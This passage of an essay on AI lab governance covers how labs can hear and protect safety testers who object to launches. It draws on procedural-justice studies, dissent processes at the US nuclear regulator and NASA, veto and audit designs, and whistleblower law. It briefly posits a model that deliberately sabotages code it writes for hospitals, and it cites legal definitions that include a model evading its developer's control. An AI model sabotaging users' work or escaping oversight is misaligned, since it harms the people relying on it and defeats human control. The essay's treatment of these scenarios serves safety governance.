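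Explanations matter to researchers too. One study in Brockner and Wiesenfeld's review followed 106 authors who had submitted articles to the *Journal of Applied Psychology* and received either a rejection or an invitation to revise. A good explanation did more to make the decision seem fair to the rejected authors than to those invited to revise. The rejected authors were experts whose careful work had been turned down, so they resemble safety researchers more than most people in this literature do, although a rejected article is a smaller matter than a model that one thinks could kill people.

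### Why people want a hearing even if it changes nothing

Thibaut and Walker thought people wanted process control because it could get them a better outcome. Allan Lind and Tom Tyler offered a different explanation, the group value model, in *The Social Psychology of Procedural Justice* (1988). They argued that people care about their standing in the groups they belong to, and look for signs of it in how those in charge treat them. An executive who listens to Dana shows that the company thinks she is worth listening to, and she may value that even if the launch goes ahead.

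Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested the idea in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990). An experimenter set students a goal for a task. Some students could give their views before the experimenter fixed the goal, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Students who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest. Those who spoke afterwards, when their views could no longer change the goal, still thought it fairer than did those who had no chance to speak. A feeling of control accounted for only part of the benefit of voice.

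The result supports Lind and Tyler, because a wish for a better outcome cannot easily explain why people value a hearing that comes too late to affect the decision. It also supports Thibaut and Walker to some extent, since the earlier hearing did more good. The practical lesson for a lab is to hear testers before the decision, or afterwards if a real emergency leaves no time before it. But the students had a small task and a single encounter with the experimenter, so they had no history of being repeatedly heard and then ignored.

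People may also care about fairness because they want others to act rightly, whether or not they themselves gain money or standing. Cropanzano and colleagues (2001) review this moral virtues model alongside instrumental and relational explanations, which correspond roughly to those of Thibaut and Walker and of Lind and Tyler, respectively. The moral model probably fits a safety researcher best, because the people she is trying to protect are mostly strangers outside the company. A respectful hearing could reassure her about her own position without easing her worry about them.

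### Objections that never change anything

If people speak up repeatedly and nothing improves, they may resent the decision more than if nobody had asked them. Psychologists call this the frustration effect. In *Distributive and procedural justice* (1977), Robert Folger examined how people's reactions to unfair treatment depend on whether they can object and whether the treatment improves.

Whether a hearing wins acceptance probably depends on what people conclude from experience. After one launch, Dana can think of several innocent reasons why her report made no difference. After five, the most likely explanation may be that the executive had made up her mind before each meeting. If so, the hearings slightly deceived Dana and wasted the time she spent preparing, on top of the original disagreement.

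Experiments that last an hour are unlikely to detect this, so they may make voice without influence look more useful to a company than it would be over several years. A manager might gain some goodwill by consulting people whose views he intends to ignore, but he risks much more distrust if they notice. Safety researchers are especially likely to notice, because their job is to look for hidden flaws.

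Testers may accept that most launches go ahead if they can see that their reports led to a repeated test, a narrower release or a better filter. A lab therefore doesn't need to give in to a fixed share of objections to avoid the frustration effect. If the reports never change anything, the lab should find out whether the testers are always wrong or the procedure isn't using what they find.

### Procedure matters most when the outcome is bad

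A tester has little reason to think hard about the procedure when the company follows their advice. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) found across 45 independent samples that the fairness of a procedure had a stronger effect on people's reactions when the outcome was unfair or unfavourable to them. The outcome also mattered more when the procedure was unfair, and people reacted especially badly to an unfair procedure and a bad outcome together.

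The studies covered a wide range of decisions. Some of them suggest how a lab could treat the staff it overrules:

- Among 597 shop employees who had kept their jobs in a round of layoffs, a clear explanation of the layoffs did more for commitment to the company when the company had provided poorly for those it let go.
- Among 732 clerical workers whose employer banned smoking, thorough information and a considerate manner did most to win acceptance from the heaviest smokers.
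- In a laboratory study, 102 students did clerical work for fair or unfair pay. They stole most from the experimenter when he had paid them unfairly and also used a poor method to set the pay or treated them insensitively.

A fair procedure could not make the smoking ban less restrictive, but the heaviest smokers accepted it more readily when the employer took care to explain it.

Another study resembles the release process more closely because its participants, like safety staff, gave advice and someone else decided. In it, 109 middle and senior managers in 20 existing teams worked on a strategy problem. The researchers separately varied whether the leader's decision reflected the members' preferences and whether the leader showed attention to their views, for instance by taking notes and rephrasing their statements. They measured the managers' commitment to the decision and trust in the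 leader, both of which a lab would want to keep after overruling its advisers.

Brockner and Wiesenfeld offer several explanations. One is that people who get a bad outcome ask whether it could easily have been better, and an unfair procedure makes a better one easy to imagine. Dana can more easily picture a delayed launch if she knows the executive never opened her report. Another is that people use the procedure to predict later decisions. If the executive weighed the evidence properly this time, Dana may expect to win when her evidence is stronger.

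Some evidence for the pattern also comes from outside the United States. The review includes samples from Germany, Hong Kong and the Netherlands, and Grootelaar and van den Bos (2018), in *How Litigants in Dutch Courtrooms Come to Trust Judges*, argue that the link between fair procedure and trust in judges depends on the outcome and on how much it matters to the litigant. But the finding is less uniform than the 45 samples suggest. Brockner and Wiesenfeld name several other studies that found no such interaction and a few that found the opposite. They did not calculate an average effect because the studies measured such different reactions.

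People's opinions of themselves often follow the opposite pattern. In a study of 69 students who had just received their exam results, a fair procedure did not soften the effect of a bad outcome on self-esteem in the usual way, probably because someone who fails under a fair procedure has nobody else to blame. A tester who loses the argument after a full hearing may trust the company more and herself less. That would be useful if she had misjudged the danger, but if she was right, she might keep quiet about the next flaw.

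Colquitt, Conlon and colleagues statistically combined the results of 183 studies of fairness at work in a 2001 meta-analysis. Employees who thought their employer's procedures were fair tended to be more committed and more trusting. However, many such studies measure opinions about procedures and employers in the same survey, so they cannot show which came first. Someone who likes the company for other reasons may judge its procedures more favorably. The experiments are better evidence of cause, but they mostly tested students over short periods.

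Earlier research, as Brockner and Wiesenfeld summarise it, found that people's satisfaction with a particular result depends more on whether the outcome was fair, while their view of the institution behind it depends more on whether the procedure was fair. Dana might therefore still think the launch was a mistake but accept that the executive was entitled to make the decision. A lab that sometimes overrules its safety staff has to rely on this kind of acceptance, called perceived legitimacy, which is the belief among those affected that the decision-maker is entitled to decide and that the decision deserves acceptance.

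### When people think one outcome is morally required

The psychologist Linda Skitka thought that most research on fairness had left out people's moral convictions. She used the term "moral mandate" for a strong moral position on a particular question, such as the belief that a certain defendant must go free. In *Do the Means Always Justify the Ends*, Skitka (2002) argued that people are highly motivated to protect these positions because they express values central to who they are. Someone with a moral mandate would then judge a decision mainly by whether the outcome matched that position.

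Skitka and Houston (2001), in *When Due Process Is of No Consequence*, tested this with invented newspaper reports of a murder case. They first asked 61 students about trials in general. The students strongly agreed that justice requires courts to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. On average, they were neutral about whether they could tolerate some guilty people going free for lack of proof.

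Another 136 students each read one of 12 versions of the murder report. The defendant was clearly guilty, clearly innocent, or neither. Readers learned this from information the police did not have, such as his boasts to friends about the murders. The detective either told the truth or lied to the magistrate to get a search warrant. The court then convicted or acquitted the defendant.

When readers knew whether the defendant was guilty, they judged the fairness of the outcome almost entirely by whether the verdict was correct. Correctness accounted for 41% of the variation in their ratings, and the honesty of the procedure for 3%. When they didn't know, the verdict made no difference and the procedure accounted for 8%, though this narrowly missed statistical significance.

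The verdict also changed what readers thought of the procedure. On a scale from −4 to +4, readers who knew the defendant was innocent rated the fairness of the investigation and trial at +1.66 on average if the court acquitted him and −2.21 if it convicted him. The detective was equally likely to have been honest in both groups. Skitka and Houston think that people who dislike a result look for flaws in the procedure that could explain it. Procedure still mattered to readers, who rated the trial as less fair overall when the detective had lied.

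Perhaps a lying detective was too mild a violation to matter much. In a further experiment, 123 students read about a defendant who was either executed after a proper trial or shot dead on his way into court by a victim's father. Fairness ratings for the two deaths did not differ significantly among students who knew he was guilty, or among those who knew he was innocent. Only students who were unsure of his guilt rated the execution as significantly fairer, at +0.35 compared with −1.29 for the shooting.

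Each comparison between procedures involved only about 20 readers on each side, and an experiment of that size can easily miss a modest effect. The results show that procedure mattered much less than the verdict, but it may still have had some effect. The readers were also judging a trial in which they had no part. Someone who has helped to gather the evidence and argued her case in person might care more about the procedure.

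Skitka and Elizabeth Mullen found something similar in a real dispute. In 2000, American officials took Elián González, a young Cuban boy, from his relatives in Miami by force so that he could return to his father. Skitka and Mullen surveyed a national random sample several weeks before the raid, just after it, and on the day he left for Cuba. The strength of people's moral mandates best predicted whether they accepted the decision and thought it fair. Adding their earlier opinion of the government's procedures did not significantly improve the prediction. This is stronger evidence than a single survey would provide, because people gave that opinion before they knew how the case would end.

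### The dispute and later studies

Jaime Napier and Tom Tyler re-examined the evidence in 2008 and challenged these conclusions, arguing that procedural fairness still matters to people with strong moral convictions. Skitka and Mullen (2008) defended their original analysis. They maintained that what people thought of a procedure before a decision had little or no effect on whether they later accepted the decision or thought its outcome fair. They conceded that these earlier opinions sometimes predicted how fair people later judged the procedure to be, even when people had a moral stake in the outcome.

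On Skitka and Mullen's account, a fair review may do little to change Dana's mind if she thinks the lab's launch was morally wrong, but she may still say the review was fair. She might then trust the same reviewers with a later case she feels less strongly about.

Mayer, Greenbaum and colleagues (2009) found a similar limit for voice (having a say in a decision), which is closer to what labs offer. In the two studies in *When do fair procedures not matter* (108 and 277 participants), voice did not improve people's view of the procedure or the outcome when the outcome violated something central to their personal or social identity. These participants tended to fault the procedure because they doubted that the decision-maker had considered their opinions.

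A safety researcher who has built her career on preventing the kind of release her employer just approved may sincerely report that nobody listened to her, even if people in the meeting did. She may also be right, because executives sometimes ignore evidence. But her complaint after the decision is weaker evidence of an unfair procedure than the same complaint made beforehand, or a record of who read her report.

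### Two predictions for safety researchers

Research on fair procedures and research on moral mandates lead to different predictions about staff whom executives overrule. In the research on fair procedures, people are most sensitive to procedure when the outcome goes against them. A lab that hears overruled staff early, answers their evidence and explains its decision should therefore lose fewer of them than a lab that does not. The procedure should make much less difference to staff who agreed with the release.

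The second prediction is that a fair procedure will not keep safety researchers from leaving when they think a release puts lives at risk. They think the company must not go ahead, so they judge the decision by whether the release happened. Those who had a full hearing would therefore leave about as often as those who had none. Some would also think worse of the procedure after the release than before, even though it had not changed.

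Which prediction fits better probably depends on how certain and how morally committed the researcher is. A tester seldom knows that a model will cause a disaster in the way that some of Skitka and Houston's readers knew the defendant was innocent. Dana has found a flaw, but whether criminals will exploit it depends on their skill, their other tools and how quickly engineers can fix it. She seems more like the readers who did not know whether the defendant was guilty, and for them a fair procedure did seem to help.

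But a person can be unsure how dangerous a model is and still be certain that releasing it is wrong. She might put the chance that it contributes to mass deaths at 2% and think that no company may impose such a risk on people who never agreed to it. More evidence about the model would change her mind only if it brought the chance close to zero. Skitka, Bauman and Mullen (2016), in *Morality and Justice*, note that morality can feel like an external standard that should outweigh individuals' preferences. To her, an explanation of the commercial reasons for launching would not address the objection.

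Some researchers may also have moral convictions about the procedure. A researcher might believe that a lab must never release a model before outsiders have tested it. He would then see skipping the outside test as a moral violation in itself, and restoring it might be enough to keep him at the lab. The two predictions would agree in his case, since the fair procedure is also the outcome he demands.

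A lab could test the predictions by asking safety staff before each major decision how strongly they feel about it, whether they see it as a moral question, and how fair they think the procedure is. It could then compare their answers with who stayed. Asking only afterwards would not work, because the outcome may change their answers. A single lab that overrules 20 people in a year and loses three of them still could not separate the effect of the procedure from chance, so several labs would have to pool their results over some years.

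Safety researchers differ from the participants in the existing studies in ways that could make them either more or less likely to accept a decision because the procedure was fair. Most participants had something to lose themselves, such as pay, a job or a legal case, whereas a tester usually objects on other people's behalf, which could make moral conviction more important. Safety researchers also choose to work at a frontier lab, often knowing that it will release models they have doubts about. They may therefore be more willing than the students to accept a disputed decision, as long as it follows rules they knew about when they joined.

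Until better evidence exists, a designer could reasonably assume that each prediction is true of some staff. A fair procedure is worth having because it may keep undecided staff, and it is a small burden compared with losing them. But if those with the strongest convictions leave anyway, the lab still has the problem that worried Hirschman, and the staff who remain may be less likely to object to a bad decision.

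### How a fair procedure can release a dangerous model

Brockner and Wiesenfeld say that they study perceived fairness, not objective fairness. Perceived fairness has even less to do with whether a decision is good. The students who gave their views after the experimenter had set the goal thought the procedure fairer than those who gave none, but their views could not have improved the goal. A lab could likewise raise its staff's fairness ratings by hearing their views after it had already decided on a release, without making its models any safer.

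This can happen without bad faith. Suppose a lab tests whether a new model can help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, but nobody thinks to test whether it sabotages the code it writes for users. The chief executive reads every report, meets every tester and answers each objection in writing. The staff all agree that the review was fair, and they are satisfied with the launch. Six weeks later, engineers find flaws that the model deliberately put in software at several hospitals.

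Equally, a chief executive might cancel a launch on a hunch without consulting anyone. The testers could reasonably call that unfair, even if the hunch turned out to be right. If she kept deciding this way, her decisions would probably get worse, because people with useful evidence would stop bringing it to her.

Some features of a fair procedure tend to improve decisions. Accurate evidence helps directly. A way to correct mistakes limits the damage from a wrong decision, and bias suppression keeps the launch date from influencing how executives read a test result. Voice helps when staff know something executives don't and speak in time to affect the decision. Courtesy and a clear explanation mostly affect whether people accept the decision, although an explanation can also improve it if staff see the reasoning early enough to find errors.

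In criminal law, Bowers and Robinson distinguish between a justice system's legitimacy, which comes from fair procedures, and its credibility, which comes from punishing people in line with the community's sense of justice. Each may make people more willing to obey the law, but fair procedures don't guarantee just punishment, since a court can follow every rule and still convict the wrong person. The people who accept a verdict are also mainly those who can see the trial, whereas many people at risk from an AI model will never hear that it was reviewed.

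A lab therefore needs separate evidence on whether its decisions were good. Before each release, reviewers could write down what they expect to go wrong and how likely it is, and the lab could later compare those estimates with what users and attackers manage to do. A harmless launch would prove little on its own, since a company can take a serious risk without causing harm. But if attackers keep finding routes that the reviewers had called unlikely, the lab has a problem with its decisions, even if its staff are satisfied with the procedure.

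## Choosing how staff can object: advice, veto, formal dissent and audit

A lab that judges its decisions by later attacks learns of its mistakes only after the harm. A tester like Dana might have warned it sooner, but the effect of her warning depends on what the lab entitles her to do. From weakest to strongest, a lab can let staff give advice that leaders may reject, give advice that leaders must answer in writing, file a formal dissent and appeal to the board, withhold a required signature, or stop a launch. A stronger right makes a sound warning harder to ignore but increases the harm a mistaken one can do.

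### Advice and written reasons

Under the weakest arrangement, staff advise and leaders may reject the advice without giving a reason. This is quick and makes leaders clearly responsible for the result. It may also encourage staff to raise small worries, since a tester has less reason to withhold a weak suspicion if she knows her report cannot delay a launch by itself.

This arrangement tends to fail gradually. Executives skim the reports, testers notice, and the reports become shorter and less frank. An outsider would see only launches going ahead on schedule, until perhaps somebody resigned and mentioned warnings the company had never disclosed.

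The US State Department has run a similar system, the Dissent Channel, since 1971. Diplomats can use it to send criticism of policy to senior officials, who are required to do little in response. *Stifling Dissent*, a review of dissent procedures at six federal agencies by the watchdog group POGO, reports that one former diplomat considered the channel more like a shredder than a suggestion box. The review found few cases in which the channel worked. In one, from 2013, a diplomat's message about the confused division of authority over Afghanistan and Pakistan reached the secretary of state and led the department to reconsider its approach.

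A lab can strengthen advice with little effort by requiring leaders to explain in writing why they reject it. Harrison (2018), in *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, lists this among the good practices at the Food and Drug Administration's drug centre, where an official who decides against a recommendation must write a memo explaining why. The executive who overruled Dana would have needed perhaps an hour to write such a memo. Dana could then have checked it for errors, and the board could have read it later.

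The usual failure is a memo that would fit any objection, such as "we considered the finding and judged the remaining risk acceptable". A better rule would require the executive to state which of Dana's facts are wrong or doubtful, which risk the executive accepts, and what evidence would change the decision. If the lab publishes its memos, outsiders can recognise the failure from near-identical wording or from dates after the launch. Otherwise, they can't distinguish it from ignored advice.

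### Formal dissent at the US nuclear regulator

Formal dissent is a written objection that the organisation must record, answer and, if asked, pass to a higher level. The best-documented procedure is that of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees civilian nuclear power. The NRC created its Differing Professional Opinion process in 1980, a year after the meltdown at Three Mile Island. Like a lab's testers, NRC staff give technical judgements and leave the decision to senior managers, but they review other companies' reactors rather than their own employer's products.

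NRC (2023) sets out the steps:

1. An employee first discusses the disagreement with the managers concerned, unless circumstances prevent it. If that fails, she submits a form describing the agency's position, her own view, the likely consequences if the agency does not adopt it, and the people she would like on a review panel. A manager can submit the form for her to keep her name confidential.
2. A programme manager screens the form within 10 business days and may take 10 more to seek an informal settlement.
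3. A panel, normally of three people, forms within another 10. The chair is a senior official, usually from a different office, and one member comes from the employee's list. The panel agrees a summary of the issues with her, examines records, interviews people, and reports within 75 business days. Her motives and qualifications should play no part in the review.
4. A senior manager considers the report, which is not binding, and sends her a written decision with reasons within 30 business days.
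5. She may appeal within 15 business days to the agency's top career official, or to the commissioners themselves if her office reports to them. The appeal should take no more than 77 business days, and the result is final.

The NRC treats these periods as goals. They add up to 135 business days for a decision, or 227 (nearly eleven months) with an appeal. OpenAI released Astra two days after declaring it Critical, so a lab that copied the NRC's timetable would often answer an objection after it had already replaced the model.

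The NRC's other procedure, the Non-Concurrence Process, fits a launch better. It lets staff object to a document while it is still a draft. POGO counted an average of almost 15 of these objections a year from 2010 to 2018, compared with a little over three Differing Professional Opinions a year. POGO suggests that staff may use the draft process more because it is less involved and deals with proposals. A lab could use a short procedure of this kind before each launch and a longer one for standing policies, such as the pass mark for a test.

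The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Decision Making* points out that the employee can nominate only one person to a panel of at least three, so her nominee is always outnumbered. That seems a minor flaw, since a panel with a majority of her choosing would be just as open to bias. A more serious problem is that the manager who then decides normally heads the office that produced the disputed document, so he judges a complaint about his own staff's work. Her complaint reaches someone above him only on appeal.

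When staff send the commissioners a document that is the subject of a Differing Professional Opinion, they must enclose the case file. This rule is particularly worth copying. The equivalent at a lab would be to attach any dissents to every launch recommendation that goes to the chief executive or the board.

### Use, results and fear of retaliation

Dissent at the NRC sometimes changes how the agency works. In 2019, according to POGO, an employee objected to the agency's position on a reactor fuel issue, lost, and appealed. The appeal led the agency to clarify its policies and change several processes, and its top career official thanked him in writing. His objection would have changed nothing if the procedure had ended with the first decision. The appeal stage was itself a reform that NRC (2002) recommended after a review of an earlier version of the process.

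The senior officials and other staff Harrison interviewed largely agreed that the NRC would keep both procedures even if no objection ever changed a decision, because it values giving staff a formal answer. A lab should be wary of that view because of the frustration effect, and Harrison also warns that people who distrust the process may stop using it.

The evidence on retaliation is more worrying:

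- In a 2013 survey, 75% of respondents who had used the Non-Concurrence Process said they had received poor performance reviews afterwards, as Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) reported.
- In a 2016 survey of people who had submitted a Differing Professional Opinion, every respondent reported some negative consequence, such as losing duties or being left out of meetings.
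- In a 2015 survey of the whole agency, 20% of respondents did not believe they could raise concerns without fear of retaliation.

The figures for dissenters come from small groups, since at about three submissions a year, "every respondent" may mean a few dozen people at most. Those with a grievance also had more reason to answer. The surveys record what people believed had happened to them, and a poor review can have causes other than dissent. The agency-wide figure is harder to dismiss, because a fifth of the staff would have had a reason to keep quiet even if no manager had ever punished anyone.

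The fear has also lasted a long time. The 2002 review recommended steps to reduce it. Sixteen years later, *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (Lochbaum, 2018) described a 100-page internal study of reprisal, written by Renee Pedersen, who had managed the agency's dissent programmes for many years. Managers' attitudes may explain part of the fear. One regional director who filed a dissent complained in 2017 that senior executives had called such filings "nuclear bombs".

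An outsider therefore learns little from the number of filings, as Harrison also points out. They would learn more from how long answers take, how often an objection or appeal changes something, and whether objectors still get good assignments two years later.

### NASA after Columbia

NASA set up a limited channel for reporting safety concerns after the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, and added a broader dissent process after losing Columbia in 2003. During Columbia's last flight, engineers worried that a piece of foam had damaged a wing and asked for pictures of the wing, but managers did not obtain them. The shuttle broke up on re-entry, killing its crew of seven.

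Under NASA's rules for managing space-flight programmes, a team member can agree with a decision, disagree but support it, or raise a formal dissent. For a formal dissent, the two sides write a joint document with the facts they agree on and each side's position, reasons and recommendation. They send it to the next level of management and notify the level above. The manager's decision goes to the dissenter and into the project's record. A dissenter who is still dissatisfied can appeal upwards, as far as NASA's administrator. When time is short, the two sides can present their cases orally and write them up afterwards.

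The joint document would suit a lab because it separates disputes about evidence from disputes about risk. Dana and the product lead might find they agree that the trick works in three attempts out of ten, and disagree only about how many criminals would use it. The executive could then concentrate on that question.

The Columbia investigators also wanted an engineering authority independent of the shuttle programme. NASA now separates programme managers, who are responsible for cost, schedule and results, from technical authorities for engineering, safety and crew health, who have their own funding and chain of command. A manager who wants to waive a technical requirement needs the relevant authority's agreement. At a lab, the head of safety might likewise control the pass marks for safety tests, so that a product executive could not lower one to meet a launch date.

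A technical authority can fail if its members depend on the programme for their next job, or if granting waivers becomes routine. An outsider with access to the records would see a growing list of waivers, each properly signed. There is less evidence on how well NASA's arrangements work than on the NRC's. When Harrison compared the two, NASA's only performance measures for its dissent process were some questions in its staff surveys.

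### Several vetoes or one decision-maker

A lab could go further and require several parties to approve the launch itself. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued for this when OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. He worried that its procedure treated decisions to proceed and decisions to halt the same way. He wanted the four groups with a role in the framework (the Preparedness team, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), the company's leadership and the board) to all have to approve any potentially risky deployment and any decision to continue development past a checkpoint. Each group would also be able to halt work in an emergency. He expected people to disagree often without using their veto.

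Giving several reviewers a veto can stop more dangerous launches, but it also delays more safe ones, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a reviewer blocks half of all dangerous launches and, by mistake, 10% of safe ones. If four such reviewers judge independently and any one of them can block a launch, they stop about 94% of the dangerous launches (1 − 0.5⁴) but also about 34% of the safe ones (1 − 0.9⁴). Among 100 launches, two of them dangerous, the four would on average catch nearly one more dangerous launch than a single reviewer would, and hold up about 24 more safe ones. Those delays, if short, are worth accepting to prevent mass deaths but hard to justify for a fault that engineers could fix in a day.

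The benefit also depends on how independent the reviewers are. At OpenAI, the four groups would have relied largely on the same test results, so all of them could have missed a danger that nobody had tested for.

Mowshowitz thought vetoes would have prevented the Challenger launch, which engineers could advise against but not block. The history only partly supports him. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised against launching in the cold. A NASA manager criticised the advice but said he would not launch against the contractor's recommendation. Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers and recommended the launch. Thiokol thus had something close to a veto, but the managers who controlled it were anxious to please NASA, their customer.

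One argument for a single decision-maker is that it is clear who is responsible. When four people sign, each can assume that the others checked the difficult part, and after a disaster each can blame the other three. A veto can also distort the judgement of the person who has it, because a reviewer who would be blamed for a disaster but not for a delay has good reason to keep saying no. Reviewers could also block a launch by stalling, which is why OpenAI denies the SAG a "filibuster".

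A time limit would address much of this concern. The lab could let the head of safety block a launch for ten working days, during which the board would have to uphold or lift the block. This would stop the chief executive from launching over a fresh objection, without letting the head of safety delay the launch indefinitely. The lab would also need to decide what happens if the board does nothing. The block could lapse for a minor update, but it should probably stand for a model at the Critical level, because an accidental delay does less damage than an accidental release.

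When sign-off fails, every launch still has a complete set of signatures, so an outsider can't tell whether the models were safe or the signatories never felt free to refuse. It helps to know who appointed the signatories, whether any of them has ever refused, and what happened to that person afterwards.

### The authority to stop work

The strongest right lets one employee stop the work without anyone's agreement. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes this right in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, for a hypothetical government programme to build AI that matches humans at every mental task. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run through a designated contact. Keeping it halted would require a written justification within about an hour, then approval from increasingly senior people, with the board making the final decision.

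Giving staff the power to pause work has precedents in industry. Anyone on a Toyota production line may pull a cord to stop it if they suspect a threat to quality or safety, and many construction and manufacturing firms let workers refuse dangerous tasks. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that someone could abuse this power to sabotage the project. In a milder version, staff would submit pause requests that a risk team must review quickly, but this may be too slow if a model can do serious damage within minutes.

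This right probably suits training better than launches. Halting a training run for an hour loses some computing time, so a lab can tolerate many false alarms, and staff can get used to raising them. Cancelling an announced launch is expensive and public, so few junior employees would do it on a suspicion, even if the rules allowed it. The right is therefore likely to fail because nobody uses it, and an outsider would see a generous policy and a year without a stop. To check whether staff are afraid to act, a lab could run drills or ask them what they would do in a specific case.

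### What auditors and outside evaluators add

Staff can have strong rights to object and still achieve little if the board never hears that they have used them. Directors work part-time and mostly learn about the company from its executives. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, recommends an internal audit team, which is common in banking. The team works inside the company but reports to the board instead of senior management, and it tells the board how far to trust the executives' account of the risks.

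In Dana's case, an internal auditor could check whether her report reached the executive unedited and whether the promised fix arrived. Schuett also sees internal auditors as a contact for whistleblowers, since staff could show them confidential material without taking it outside the company. But executives may influence the audit team informally, and few people know both auditing and AI. When Schuett wrote, no frontier developer appeared to have an internal audit team. Internal auditors judge how a company manages its risks, so they could not replace the tester who finds the flaw or the board that decides an appeal.

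Management has less influence over outside reviewers. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) propose that independent firms check whether a lab follows its own safety framework. Employees sometimes tell such reviewers about problems they have kept from senior managers, although others may say less to an outsider. By May 2025, Anthropic and G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, had committed to such reviews.

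A compliance review can be only as demanding as the rules it checks. If OpenAI's chief executive launched a model before the SAG had finished reading the reports, a reviewer might correctly find full compliance, because the 2025 framework allows this. Homewood and colleagues distinguish compliance from adequacy, which is whether the framework would control the risks if everyone followed it. Even their most thorough option has a review only every 12 months, which is too infrequent for a dispute about next week's launch. A lab could still agree to hold back certain releases until it had corrected any serious breach the reviewers found.

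Embedded evaluators could notice problems sooner because they work alongside the lab's staff. They can hear a tester's worry over lunch and run their own test the same afternoon. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to commit his company to accepting such evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. In November, OpenAI named the four organisations for its first phase. But evaluators can stay only as long as the company allows it, and neither promise gave them a vote on releases. A tester who confides in one gains an ally and possibly a second opinion, but still has no right to an answer from the executive.

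The White House Accord on Super Intelligence adds a promise to the government. President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, signed it on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. In December it was little more than two months old and did not yet have much of a record. A signature does not show that a company has hired an auditor, so outsiders should look for the auditor's name, what the auditor may inspect, and whether staff can contact the auditor or the committee without going through their managers. The committee would be a natural place for staff to appeal if the company's rules allow it.

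### Scoring two designs

Leventhal's six rules of fair procedure offer a way to compare designs before a lab adopts one. The first design here is purely advisory and follows OpenAI's 2025 framework. The second keeps those rules and adds four clauses:

- Any tester may file a written dissent before launch, and it goes to the chief executive unedited.
- Three people who had no part in the launch recommendation, one of them from the tester's list, report on the dissent within five working days.
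- The chief executive answers in writing, and the tester may appeal to the board's safety committee.
- The launch waits for the report and any appeal, for up to ten working days in total.

A design scores 0 on a rule if no clause supports it, 1 if a clause supports it partly or leaders can set that clause aside, and 2 if a clause guarantees it. The scores are the author's own judgments, meant as an illustration, and another reader could reasonably change several.

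| Rule | Advisory design | With formal dissent |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 1: every covered model goes through the same review, but leadership may decide without the SAG | 1: the exception remains |
| Bias suppression | 0: the chief executive appoints the SAG and its chair, then decides on their advice | 1: uninvolved colleagues examine the dissent, but the chief executive still decides |
| Accuracy | 1: the Safeguards Report must state notable limitations, but the SAG has no minimum time to study it | 2: a panel must examine the disputed evidence before launch |
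| Correctability | 1: the board may reverse a decision, but nobody has to refer one to it | 2: the tester can take the case to the board before launch |
| Representativeness | 1: SAG members come from several parts of the company, with no seats reserved for safety staff | 1: testers gain a hearing, but users and the public do not |
| Ethicality | 1: the company publishes its reasons for major deployments, but need not reveal that it rejected the SAG's advice | 1: the new clauses do not change what it must reveal |
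| Total out of 12 | 5 | 8 |

Most of the improvement comes from delaying the launch until the objection is resolved. Without that clause, the panel might report and the board might rule after customers had the model. The scores for accuracy and correctability would each fall back to 1, for a total of 6. A lab that lets testers formally dissent but launches while their objection is pending therefore gives them much less than it appears to.

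All six rules also count equally toward the totals, though staff may care about some more than others. If a lab's testers mainly distrust the chief executive's motives, letting the board appoint the SAG might matter more to them than all four new clauses.

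## Protecting staff who object, inside and outside the company

A right to dissent is of little use to staff who expect to suffer for using it, as many staff at the US nuclear regulator did. A frontier lab employee with a concern can tell her manager, use a reporting channel, write to the board, contact a regulator or speak in public. How well the law protects her depends on which of these she does and, to a large extent, on whether she is reporting a breach of the law or only a danger.

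US law generally protects private-sector workers only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. There is no single federal whistleblower law, and most state laws cover only reports of legal violations. A lab that launches a model against its own safety policy may not have broken any law, so an employee who reports it may have no protection.

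### Telling a manager

Suppose Dana's manager responds to her report about malware by taking her off the next evaluation. California's general whistleblower law covers employees in every industry and protects reports to managers as well as to the government. But Dana must have reasonable cause to believe her information shows a violation of the law. No general law requires a model to refuse every request for malware, so she probably has no claim. Her case would be stronger if the company had told customers that it had fixed the flaw, because she could then argue that she was reporting deception.

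New York's law is broader, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. It also protects contractors and covers reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if only one person might be significantly harmed. But OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in California.

California partly closed the gap with SB 53, a law on frontier AI in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ computing operations (METR, 2026). "Large" developers, with revenue above $500 million a year, must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. Any employee who reports that a large developer is breaking its framework is therefore reporting a violation of the law, and has the same protection as someone who reports fraud.

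Dana's protection therefore depends on what her employer has promised. If its framework requires the safeguards report to state notable limitations, and a manager deleted her finding from it, she can report the deletion. She has no breach to report if the executive read the finding and accepted the risk, as the framework allows. A lab can also leave its staff less to report by making vaguer commitments. It may revise the framework too, provided it publishes a justification for any material change.

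SB 53 goes further for "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger to the public even if nobody has broken a law. The Institute for Law & AI thinks this group probably includes most employees whose work relates to AI safety, but a court could limit it to people who deal with catastrophic risks. An information security employee can't be sure whether she is covered until she has taken the risk of reporting.

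The danger must also come from a catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
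- by evading the control of its developer or user.

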